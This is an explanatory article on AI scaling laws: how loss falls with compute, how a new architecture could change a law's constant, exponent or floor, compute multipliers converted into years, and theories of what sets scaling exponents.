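# Whether AI scaling laws will hold for future architectures, and who has to prove it

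## Scaling laws, architectures and the claim in dispute

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's prediction error to the size of the model, the quantity of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Groups at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind worked out the modern versions between 2017 and 2022, mostly for language models, and developers use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. When error has fallen along a smooth curve while computation grew by many orders of magnitude, forecasters may also extend the curve to systems that nobody has built yet.

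All of these curves come from existing designs, and most of the well-known ones describe the transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots. A kind of network not yet invented might follow the same curve, a lower one parallel to it, or a steeper one. People who forecast AI disagree about which to expect and about who has to produce the evidence.

### How to read a scaling curve

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is its average error on text that was not in its training data. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Most papers use natural logarithms and report loss in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability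 of about 14%.

Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) use an approximation that has since become standard: about six operations per parameter per training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The same amount of compute can therefore train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. The split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal.

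If one finds the best split at every budget and plots the resulting loss against compute, the points tend to fall near a curve of this form, here in the notation of Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*:

L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(−γ)

L(C) is the loss at compute C. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which according to the fit no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal predictor. C0 is a reference budget that the researcher picks for convenience. The constant A is the reducible loss at that budget, and a smaller A moves the whole curve down towards the floor. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

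DeepMind's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives a corrected fit to DeepMind's experiments, with a floor of about 1.82 nats. The fit predicts a loss of about 1.97 for Chinchilla, of which only about 0.16 is reducible. The exponent for compute is 0.178, so ten times the compute would shrink the reducible part to 10^(−0.178), or about two thirds, of its size and lower the total loss from 1.97 to 1.92. The typical probability on the right token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%. Halving the reducible part would take about 49 times the compute. If the fit has the floor right, the typical probability would never pass 16.2%.

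That last condition matters because nobody has measured the floor. It is estimated as the value that makes the formula fit best, which was 1.69 in DeepMind's own fit.

### From 2017 to 2022

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) carried out the first broad study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They used about 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of data. In every domain, error fell as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by the same proportion. The exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, much shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that most earlier theory predicted. With very little data, the models did hardly better than guessing, and the researchers expected the curves to flatten with enough data, as error approached an irreducible minimum.

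They also found, more importantly for this dispute, that better architectures and training methods shifted the curve down but did not change its steepness. This became the standard view, and much forecasting relies on it. The finding rested on six network designs across four domains. Only some of the domains had more than one design, and the curves had data rather than compute on the horizontal axis.

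Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss followed power laws in parameters, data and compute, and the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. The network's shape had little effect, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. They concluded that most of any extra compute should go into bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Developers did roughly that. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

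Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models, estimated in three ways how best to split compute between parameters and training tokens, and found that the two should grow in about equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation.

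To explain the 2020 error, Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each training step, which developers normally lower over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. A loss measured partway through such a run, before the rate has come down, is worse than the loss of a run planned to stop there, and this biased the comparison between more data and more parameters. Most of the 2020 models were also very small. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed most of the discrepancy to the fact that Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song recomputed the Chinchilla formula with the 2020 counting method and model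 sizes, they got nearly the 2020 answer, and in their own small training runs the schedule made little difference. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) identifies further causes. In that study, the exponent for model size fell to 0.70 after the researchers counted the compute in the network's last layer, to 0.60 after they corrected the warm-up at the start of training, and to 0.52 after they tuned the optimizer for each size, close to the 0.50 that corresponds to equal growth in parameters and data.

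The 2022 law also had flaws. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that one of the three fits was wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. That fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, had about 20. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) find a bias in another of the three methods that amounts to 6.5% of the training budget for Meta's Llama 3. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows, whereas the Chinchilla formula keeps it nearly constant. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times beyond the range of the data, the two recommendations differ by more than a factor of ten. The 20-to-1 rule also only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often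 train small models on far more data than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

Two conclusions seem safe from these results, which all concern one architecture. Competent groups can misfit a scaling law and plan several years of training runs around it, and a scaling exponent depends on more than the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted no floor, got an exponent for compute of about 0.05. The corrected Chinchilla fit has 0.178, and Chen and colleagues got 0.111 for a plain transformer on a public collection of web text. These differences come from the data, the training recipe and the treatment of the floor. To learn whether architecture also changes the exponent, researchers have to compare designs within a single study, on the same data and with equally careful tuning.

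### Architectures and paradigms

An architecture is the design of the network: what its layers compute and how they connect. Four kinds come up repeatedly in this debate.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. It was the leading design for language before 2017. Because each step depends on the one before, training is hard to spread over many chips, and information from far back in the text tends to fade.

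A transformer uses an operation called attention, instead of a running memory, to compute its output at each position directly from all the earlier tokens in its window. In training, it processes all positions at once. But the computation attention requires grows with the square of the length of the text.

A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer in which some layers have many parallel copies, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have a very large number of parameters while using only a fraction of them at any step. Hoffmann and colleagues cite one from 2021 with 1.7 trillion parameters. The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies to such models only if one counts just the active parameters.

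State-space models return to a fixed-size memory, like the LSTM's, but update it by a simpler rule that allows parallel training. Their main attraction is that the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

These four all learn by using gradient descent (many small steps in the direction that lowers the loss) to adjust their parameters so that they predict the next token of a large body of text. Here, "paradigm" means what a system learns, from what data and by what learning rule. A system that learned mainly from its own experience in an environment, or that kept learning after deployment by a rule other than gradient descent, would belong to a different paradigm even if it contained a transformer.

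People on both sides use "architecture" and "paradigm" interchangeably, and much of their argument depends on it. Evidence that LSTMs and transformers obey similar laws is evidence about architectures, and only weak evidence about paradigms. Researchers can at least train a new architecture on the same text and plot its loss on the same chart. A new paradigm may have no such loss, in which case asking whether the scaling law carries over has no clear meaning until someone says which quantity is supposed to scale.

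### Three trends that are easy to confuse

The fall of loss with compute is what a scaling law describes. The recipe stays fixed, the budget varies, and dates play no part.

Algorithmic efficiency tracks how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given level of performance. If an old method needs three times the compute of a new one for the same loss, the new one has a compute multiplier of 3. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) start from an earlier estimate that such gains multiplied to 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. In small-scale experiments and the literature, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They argue that most of the remainder comes from changes whose benefit grows with the compute budget, above all the replacement of LSTMs by transformers. Since the compute budgets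 of notable models grew about fourfold a year, some of the apparently steady algorithmic progress may be due to the increase in compute.

The rise of capabilities is also a trend over time, but it is measured by test scores or by the tasks that systems can complete. In 2021 a panel of 73 forecasters predicted that the best score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022. The capabilities forecast was far too low, even though loss was still falling with compute as usual.

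Loss curves, the yearly efficiency trend and growth in capabilities are different things, and an argument from one to another needs an extra premise. A decade of steady improvement in AI doesn't by itself show that scaling laws will survive the next architecture, because that improvement mixes larger budgets with better algorithms and already includes one major change of architecture. Another such change could break the transformer's loss curve but leave the yearly efficiency trend about the same. The loss curve could equally hold perfectly while capabilities stall, if budgets stop growing.

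A given loss also doesn't determine what a model can do. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 nats for Gopher and about 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1%, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. But it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and it produced toxic text at about the same rate. Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with logic, so a model can gain or lose a particular skill without changing the average much.

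Researchers who want to forecast a test score therefore fit a further curve, from loss to score. Chen and colleagues did this, and their forecast was close for a larger model they had held back as a check. This is encouraging for forecasts within one family of models, but the relation between loss and skill may not hold when the architecture changes, since two designs could reach the same average loss by being good at different things.

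### What the dispute is about

Much of the interest in this question comes from the idea of an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, the improved systems do it faster or better, and progress accelerates. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips stays fixed, so all the gains must come from better algorithms, data and training methods. How far that could go depends partly on how much better than the transformer an undiscovered architecture could be, and today's scaling laws seem to be evidence about that.

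The first dispute is whether scaling laws fitted to current architectures are evidence about future ones. On the received view, a new architecture lowers the constant in the scaling law but doesn't change the exponent, so the current curve, shifted down slightly, still describes future systems. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) presents a strong form of this view, in which the exponents are fixed and compute-optimal reducible loss falls as the one-sixth power of compute. However, Chen and colleagues report architectural changes that improve the exponent.

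Every useful innovation departs from the old curve to some degree. A design that needs 20% less compute is no reason to discard a forecast, but one that needs a thousand times less might be. The sides often don't say how large a reduction would justify discarding it, so they can agree on every measurement and still think the other is plainly wrong.

Whoever bears the burden of proof must give evidence for their claim or lose the argument by default. A forecaster with a well-tested curve can ask the doubter to produce an architecture that does not follow it. The doubter can answer that the curve only summarises the architectures people have tried, and that anyone who extends it to other architectures should have to show why it would hold for them.

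## How a new architecture can change a scaling law, and how large a change would matter

A new architecture could change the constant A, the exponent γ or the floor E, which researchers fit to data in the formula L(C) = E + A(C/C0)^(−γ). Its loss could also follow a curve that no formula of this kind describes. If the architecture comes with new data or a new training objective, its loss and the old loss measure different things. Some of these changes would barely affect a forecast, while others would make it useless. Researchers compare them by converting a difference in loss into a difference in compute.

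### The compute multiplier

Call the old design A and the new one B, and write kA and kB for their constants, since the letter A now stands for a design. Assume for the moment that both have the same floor. With a budget C, the old design gets its reducible loss down to kA(C/C0)^(−γA). The new design gets to the same point with some other budget, C′, at which kB(C′/C0)^(−γB) has the same value. Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute multiplier, m:

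m(C) = C/C′ = (kA/kB)^(1/γB) × (C/C0)^(1 − γA/γB)

The first factor is fixed. The second changes with the budget unless the two exponents are equal, in which case it is always 1. On a plot of m against compute, a flat line therefore means a better constant and a rising line means a better exponent. Chen and colleagues read their own experiments this way.

A gain is scale-invariant if m is the same at every budget and scale-dependent if it changes. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a hypothetical example in which two methods both save a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP, but at 10^25 FLOP one still saves a factor of 2 and the other saves a factor of 1,000. A claim that a design is "three times as efficient" is therefore incomplete without the budget at which the gain was measured.

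By convention, C is the old design's budget. A developer who has already switched will care more about how m changes with C′, the budget they spend on the new design. m grows faster with C′ than with C, as C′ to the power γB/γA − 1.

### Better constants and better exponents

If only the constant improves, m is (kA/kB)^(1/γ) at every budget. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) derive the same expression for data instead of compute in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, a study of machine translation. When two architectures share an exponent, the worse one can match the better one if it gets more data, and the factor needed doesn't depend on the target loss. Their exponent was about 1/4, so a design with 10% more loss needs about 1.5 times (1.1^4) as much data.

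Language-model loss curves are much shallower in compute, so a small difference in loss converts to a large difference in compute. With an exponent of 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern transformer, a model with 10% more reducible loss needs 2.8 times as much compute to make up the difference. A thousandfold gain in compute efficiency would cut reducible loss by a little under half.

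Most known improvements seem to be of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite Muon, a newer optimizer that saves about 40% over the usual one across scales, and found a flat 1.08x gain from making a transformer deeper for its width. Forecasters can't simply multiply such gains together, though. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four post-2017 changes to the transformer, the gains measured one at a time multiplied to 3.55x, but the four changes together gave only 1.33x.

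A better exponent is more valuable at large budgets because the gain compounds. Each tenfold increase in the old design's budget multiplies m by 10^(1 − γA/γB). If the exponent rises by 10%, from 0.093 to 0.102, m grows by a factor of about 1.23 per tenfold step and about 2.9 over five steps. Five steps is roughly the distance from a good academic experiment to a large commercial training run. If the exponent doubles to 0.186, m grows by a factor of about 3.2 per step and over 300 in five.

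Errors in a scaling exponent also compound when the law is extrapolated. To reconstruct efficiency gains up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gap between the exponents of LSTMs and transformers far beyond the sizes they had trained, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. When they made that gap a quarter larger or smaller, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The statistical errors in their exponents are small, but they expect tuning, the choice of loss floor and the data to affect the exponents more than the fitting procedure does.

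Researchers can also disagree about whether a known gain changes the constant or the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a flat factor of 2. Forethought cites two other studies with higher estimates, a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the advantage keeps growing with compute. The two studies disagree on the size of the gain, but if they are right that it grows, then the gain from one of the most widely used recent changes to the transformer was scale-dependent.

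### Lower floors and other shapes

If the floor depends only on the text, it should be the same for every network. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use a floor of 1.9 nats for all their designs, and Chen and colleagues fit the floor on a standard transformer and use that value for their other designs.

But a design's loss can level off above the limit that the text sets. A network that can only use the last hundred words can't beat the best possible prediction from a hundred words, however large it gets, so its fitted floor would be higher than that of a network that can use more. Once the better network's loss falls below the worse one's floor, the multiplier is undefined, because no amount of compute would let the worse network catch up. Gundlach and colleagues note this as an edge case of their definition.

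Well before that point, a lower floor looks much like a better exponent. If a new design had the same constant and exponent as their transformer curve but a floor of 1.8 instead of 1.9, the multiplier would be about 1.8 at 10^18 FLOP, 3.7 at 10^22 and 11 at 10^25. An exponent about 12% better would produce the same growth over that range. The new design wouldn't reach the old floor until about 4 × 10^31 FLOP, so nobody could check directly which had changed. The 0.1-nat difference is also smaller than the spread of published floors for web text, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.68 to 2.01. Those floors vary partly because the texts differ.

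They also report that their exponents barely change when they assume a different floor. That is reassuring about their experiments, but their models are tiny and have 2 or 3 nats of reducible loss, so shifting the floor by a tenth of a nat hardly matters. It matters a good deal for the largest models, which are much closer to the floor on any of these fits.

The curve might also stop being a power law. Under an exponential law, the reducible error shrinks by the same proportion with each fixed addition of data instead of each doubling, which is far faster. Gundlach and colleagues mention one such result. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues found that scaling can be exponential with the right measure for data pruning, which means throwing away the less useful training examples. If compute scaled like that, the old design's budget would have to grow tenfold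 to match each small, fixed addition to the new design's budget, and m would rise almost tenfold for each tenfold increase in the old design's budget. No change of shape can give more than that in the long run, short of a lower floor. The finding is a reason to doubt that power laws are inevitable, but not much of a reason to expect an architecture to escape them, because it concerns the choice of data and pruning needs a larger pool to choose from.

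A more ordinary case shows how an irregular curve can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much developers gained by switching from the 2020 advice on model size to Chinchilla's. The multiplier doesn't follow a power law. Their formula gives a gain of about 2.6x at 10^16 FLOP, none at 10^19, 3.4x at 10^22 and 7x at 10^23, though these sizes are rough because the formula assumes DeepMind's original fit is correct. A team that tested carefully from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP would have seen the gain shrink to nothing, and could reasonably have dropped the idea just before the gain began to grow again.

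### Losses that cannot be compared

Everything so far assumes that the two losses measure the same thing, which requires the same test text and the same tokenizer. Some text is easier to predict, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model with fewer and harder predictions. Counting error per character corrects for a different tokenizer, but no such correction exists for a change in what the model is learning to do.

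Researchers then have to compare designs by what the models can do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a representative training recipe and a representative public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. For each recipe or dataset, they looked for the smallest compute budget that matched a reference's score, and took the ratio of the two budgets as the multiplier. At 10^19 FLOP, the multiplier for six years of improvement was 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

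A multiplier of this kind depends on the benchmark as much as on the design. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. In one of their comparisons, at 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks but did better on held-out loss. They suspect noise in the benchmark scores.

### Crossing curves

If the new design has a better exponent but a worse constant, it loses at small budgets and wins at large ones. The curves cross where m = 1, and from the formula above that happens at

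C/C0 = (kB/kA)^(1/(γB − γA))

Suppose a new design's exponent is 10% larger than the old design's (0.102 instead of 0.093), but its reducible loss at 10^18 FLOP is 5% higher. At that size it needs 1.6 times as much compute as the old design to reach the same loss, so most teams would reject it. But the curves cross at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and by 10^25 the new design needs 2.7 times less compute than the old one. If its loss starts 10% higher, the curves cross at about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The exponents are so close that this small change in starting loss moves the crossing by a factor of more than a hundred.

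Crossings in the other direction have also been reported. Forethought describes a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that filtering the training data helps at small compute budgets but helps less as compute grows, until the best policy is not to filter at all. Patel and Han suggest that bad text uses up a small model's limited capacity, while a large model can absorb nearly everything, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the large model has to train on it dozens of times. They expect a crossing in their own data too. The Pile, a large and varied dataset, did worse in their tests than OpenWebText, which has only about 9 billion tokens, but they think the Pile would do better at larger scales because it contains more text.

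The remedy is to test at several budgets and compare slopes. This is feasible in principle, since Chen and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001 on their exponents and the gap in the example is 0.009. Tuning both designs equally well is harder. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified transformers with the settings they had tuned for the standard one, its advantage in the exponent disappeared. New designs usually start with settings chosen for old ones, so a careless test will tend to miss a better exponent, while a team that tunes only its own design will tend to report an improvement that doesn't exist.

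### From multipliers to years

A multiplier m, such as 10 or 1,000, is easier to judge when converted into the time developers would have to wait for growing budgets to give the old design the same boost. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, that wait is ln(m)/ln(g) years.

In *Trends in AI* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI puts g at about 5 for frontier language models since 2020. The table uses that rate and a slower one, 2.5, the growth rate of the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, so the slower rate may be the better guide in the long run. The second column shows how much each multiplier cuts the reducible loss on a curve with exponent 0.093.

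| Multiplier | Cut in reducible loss | Years of compute growth at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6% | 0.4 (5 months) | 0.8 (9 months) |
| 10× | 19% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 100× | 35% | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000× | 47% | 4.3 | 7.5 |

Epoch AI estimates, with a 90% interval, that compute grows 4 to 6 times a year, so a thousandfold gain would equal 3.9 to 5.0 years of growth. This conversion is meaningless if compute doesn't grow, as in a software intelligence explosion.

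A forecaster who extrapolates AI progress has normally already assumed that algorithms will improve, so only the part of a gain that exceeds the expected improvement is a surprise. Estimates of ordinary improvement vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho collects published figures that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess for all of training, including better data and the stages after pretraining, is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction works out to 2.1-fold a year, and Patel and Han got 1.57-fold at their small scale. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability level falls.

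Much of this spread comes from people measuring different things. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that three estimates agree only by coincidence. All three imply that the required compute halves every six to eight months, but two are about the cost of training a model and one is about the cost of running it. Estimates also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, and not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

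How surprising an invention is depends on the baseline. Suppose a new architecture brings a tenfold gain and takes a year to arrive. Ho's best guess for the baseline is also tenfold a year, so the forecast already included the whole gain. If the baseline is 2.1-fold a year, the gain exceeds the forecast by a factor of 4.8, which equals about a year of compute growth. A thousandfold gain in one year, the size Byrnes has in mind for a different kind of AI, would exceed the forecast by a factor of about 100 on Ho's baseline and nearly 500 on the 2.1-fold baseline.

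Even then, the dates in a forecast may move less than the table suggests, because the forecaster already expects both compute and efficiency to rise. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, the forecaster Eli Lifland puts software progress at 6.3-fold a year and compute growth at 4.5-fold. Together, these multiply to about 28-fold a year, and at that pace an unexpected thousandfold gain brings a forecast forward by about two years. The faster the progress a forecaster already expects, the less a breakthrough of a given size should change the forecast's dates.

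The gain from a better exponent grows with compute, so it doesn't equal a fixed number of years of progress. Developers' compute budgets are growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a 10% better exponent adds about 17% a year to measured efficiency, which is too small to detect in estimates as loose as these. A doubled exponent would add a factor of 5 a year, as much as the growth in compute, and would quickly be obvious.

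### What would count as breaking a forecast

A new architecture could "break" a forecast to four different degrees.

1. A shift within trend. The multiplier is about the same at every budget, and no larger than the algorithmic progress the forecaster had already assumed for the period. The old curve, moved down, still works, and the dates stand.

2. A jump above trend. The multiplier is again roughly constant but clearly exceeds what the forecaster had assumed. The slope of the curve survives and the dates move up, by an amount one can calculate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may be a recent example. In Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Arden Berg call them as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks, and the estimate Gundlach and colleagues quote is a gain equal to ten times the pretraining compute, at a much higher cost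 per answer. That would be 1.4 years of compute growth. Whether it was above trend depends, again, on whose trend.

3. A steeper law. The multiplier keeps growing with compute, because of a better exponent or a lower floor. The old curve gets worse as a guide the further one extends it, and a forecaster has to fit a new one. There is still a law to fit, however, and tests at a range of budgets can find it. How urgent this is depends on the size of the change: a 10% better exponent takes five tenfold steps to save a factor of 3, so the old forecast would stay serviceable for years. Chen and colleagues' reported gains from model growth, in which the network gets deeper during training, belong in this class.

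4. No usable law. Performance doesn't improve smoothly with compute, or the new system has no loss that anyone can compare with the old one, or the curve bends in ways that small experiments don't reveal. The forecaster can't repair the old curve by changing its numbers and needs some other kind of evidence. An architecture that nobody has yet trained at more than one budget is in the same position for the time being, even if its law later turns out to be perfectly ordinary.

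## Why the exponent might or might not depend on the architecture

Whether to expect a better exponent from a new architecture depends on what determines the exponent, and theorists disagree about that. Some derive it from the statistics of the data, which seems to imply that changing the architecture wouldn't improve it. Others derive it from parts of the network that nearly all current designs share. In some simplified cases, a different architecture or learning method gives a different exponent on the same data.

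Most of this work is about how loss falls with data or parameters, while forecasts are usually based on compute. Suppose the reducible loss is the sum of two terms, one proportional to N^(−p) and the other to D^(−q), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, the exponent for compute is pq/(p + q). In the corrected Chinchilla fit, p is 0.347 and q is 0.367, which gives a compute exponent of 0.178. This exponent is always smaller than both p and q, and it rises when either of them rises.

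### Explanations from the data

A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but faces vary in far fewer independent ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. The photographs therefore lie near a manifold, a smooth surface inside the larger space of possible images, and the number of independent directions along it is its dimension, d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives the exponent from d. It treats a trained network as predicting well near its training examples and worse further away. With D examples spread over the manifold, the distance from a new case to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data. If the error grows smoothly with that distance, the loss falls as D^(−k/d), where k is at least 2, and generally at least 4 for a network that approximates its target well with flat pieces. With k = 4,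 a 20-dimensional manifold would give an exponent of 0.2. The same reasoning applies to the number of parameters.

When the researchers generated the data with a "teacher" network, which let them choose d, the measured exponents were close to 4/d. The match was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 categories of one dataset into broader ones did not visibly change the exponent, but adding noise to the images in another changed it strongly. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task.

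The exponent can still depend on the architecture. The d in the formula is the dimension of the data as the trained network represents them. A network that ignores irrelevant variation has a smaller d, and so a steeper curve. Bahri and colleagues found that learned features scale noticeably better than random ones, and they suggested that automated searches could look for new architectures with better exponents.

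It's hard to say what the manifold would be for text, which is a sequence of separate symbols. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, use two statistics of the text itself. One is how much an ideal predictor gains from seeing more of the preceding text: with n tokens of context, its loss exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to n^(−h). The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they take to be as n^(−c). (They write γ and β for h and c.)

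The derivation takes three steps. Any correlation estimated from D tokens carries sampling noise of about D^(−1/2), so a model can't detect correlations weaker than that. Setting n^(−c) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest useful context, which grows as D^(1/(2c)). If the model makes nearly ideal use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss is that of an ideal predictor with the same context:

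L(D) − E ∝ D^(−h/(2c))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured h = 0.325 and c = 0.88, so doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text. The predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates. They had not adjusted anything in the formula to fit those curves. Measuring h requires trained models, but transformers, a state-space model and a method based on looking up matching passages all gave consistent values, so h seems to be a property of the text.

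This result is impressive but covers a short range. At the largest dataset sizes, the useful context was a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts above 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the theory implies that the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use longer contexts.

For an architecture that doesn't exist yet, the important assumption is nearly ideal use. Cagnetta and colleagues say that whether it holds depends on the architecture, and they expect shallow networks to fail it and have much worse exponents. They suggest that many deep designs, possibly including state-space models and convolutional networks, satisfy it and therefore share an exponent while differing in their constants. This agrees with the received view about new architectures, but only for those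 that satisfy the assumption.

But a power law in the loss doesn't require a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, where each step goes to a neighbouring point at random. Although these data contain no power laws, the loss followed one, with an exponent of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and the best exponential curves fitted much worse. They then trained on text that was progressively closer to real language. The exponent for parameters was 0.98 on artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it, 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer, and about 0.50 on both text generated by a two-layer transformer and real web text. The exponent for data changed less, staying between about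 0.4 and 0.55.

So the data can change the exponent a lot while the architecture stays the same. But the data alone don't determine it, as the random walks show. The obvious way to learn a random walk is to make a table of how often each step occurs, and the reducible loss of such a table eventually falls as 1/D, an exponent of 1. The transformers' exponent was only 0.75. The table has an advantage because it is built on the assumption that only the current point matters, which is true of random walks but would make it a very poor model of language.

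### Explanations from the network

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT argue that the exponents come from general features of the network and its training, and that the details of the data mostly affect the constants. They add up three sources of reducible loss.

The last step of a language model, the softmax, turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To bring a probability close to 1, training has to drive the scores far apart, but the training signal weakens as the probability approaches 1. The part of the loss that remains because of this slowdown falls as training time to the power −1/3, where training time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Since each step normally uses fresh text, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the exponent for data is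 also −1/3.

Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in a space whose dimension is the network's width, and with too many features the directions overlap and interfere. The resulting error falls as 1/width.

In layer averaging, the layers of a trained transformer make small, fairly similar corrections to the same internal state. Their errors partly cancel, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as 1/depth.

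The number of parameters N grows as width squared times depth, so with the best choice of width and depth, the two network terms together fall as N^(−1/3). The exponent for data is also 1/3, so the formula pq/(p + q) gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute.

The evidence for the first mechanism is fairly good. Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for training time freely in four models from the public Pythia family and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. DeepMind's data exponent was 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the corrected one. The evidence on width and depth is weaker. Pythia covers a limited range of sizes, and the main fits fix the exponents at their theoretical values and adjust only the constants, so they show that those values are compatible with the data but not that they fit it best. All of this evidence comes from transformers.

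A fluid near its critical point and certain magnets near theirs follow power laws with the same exponents, although they are made of different things. Physicists put such systems in one universality class, and a system leaves its class only if certain broad features change. Liu and Gore propose that today's language models form such a class. They expect mixture-of-experts models, and transformers that loop through the same layers, to have different constants but the same exponents, provided that the three mechanisms still operate.

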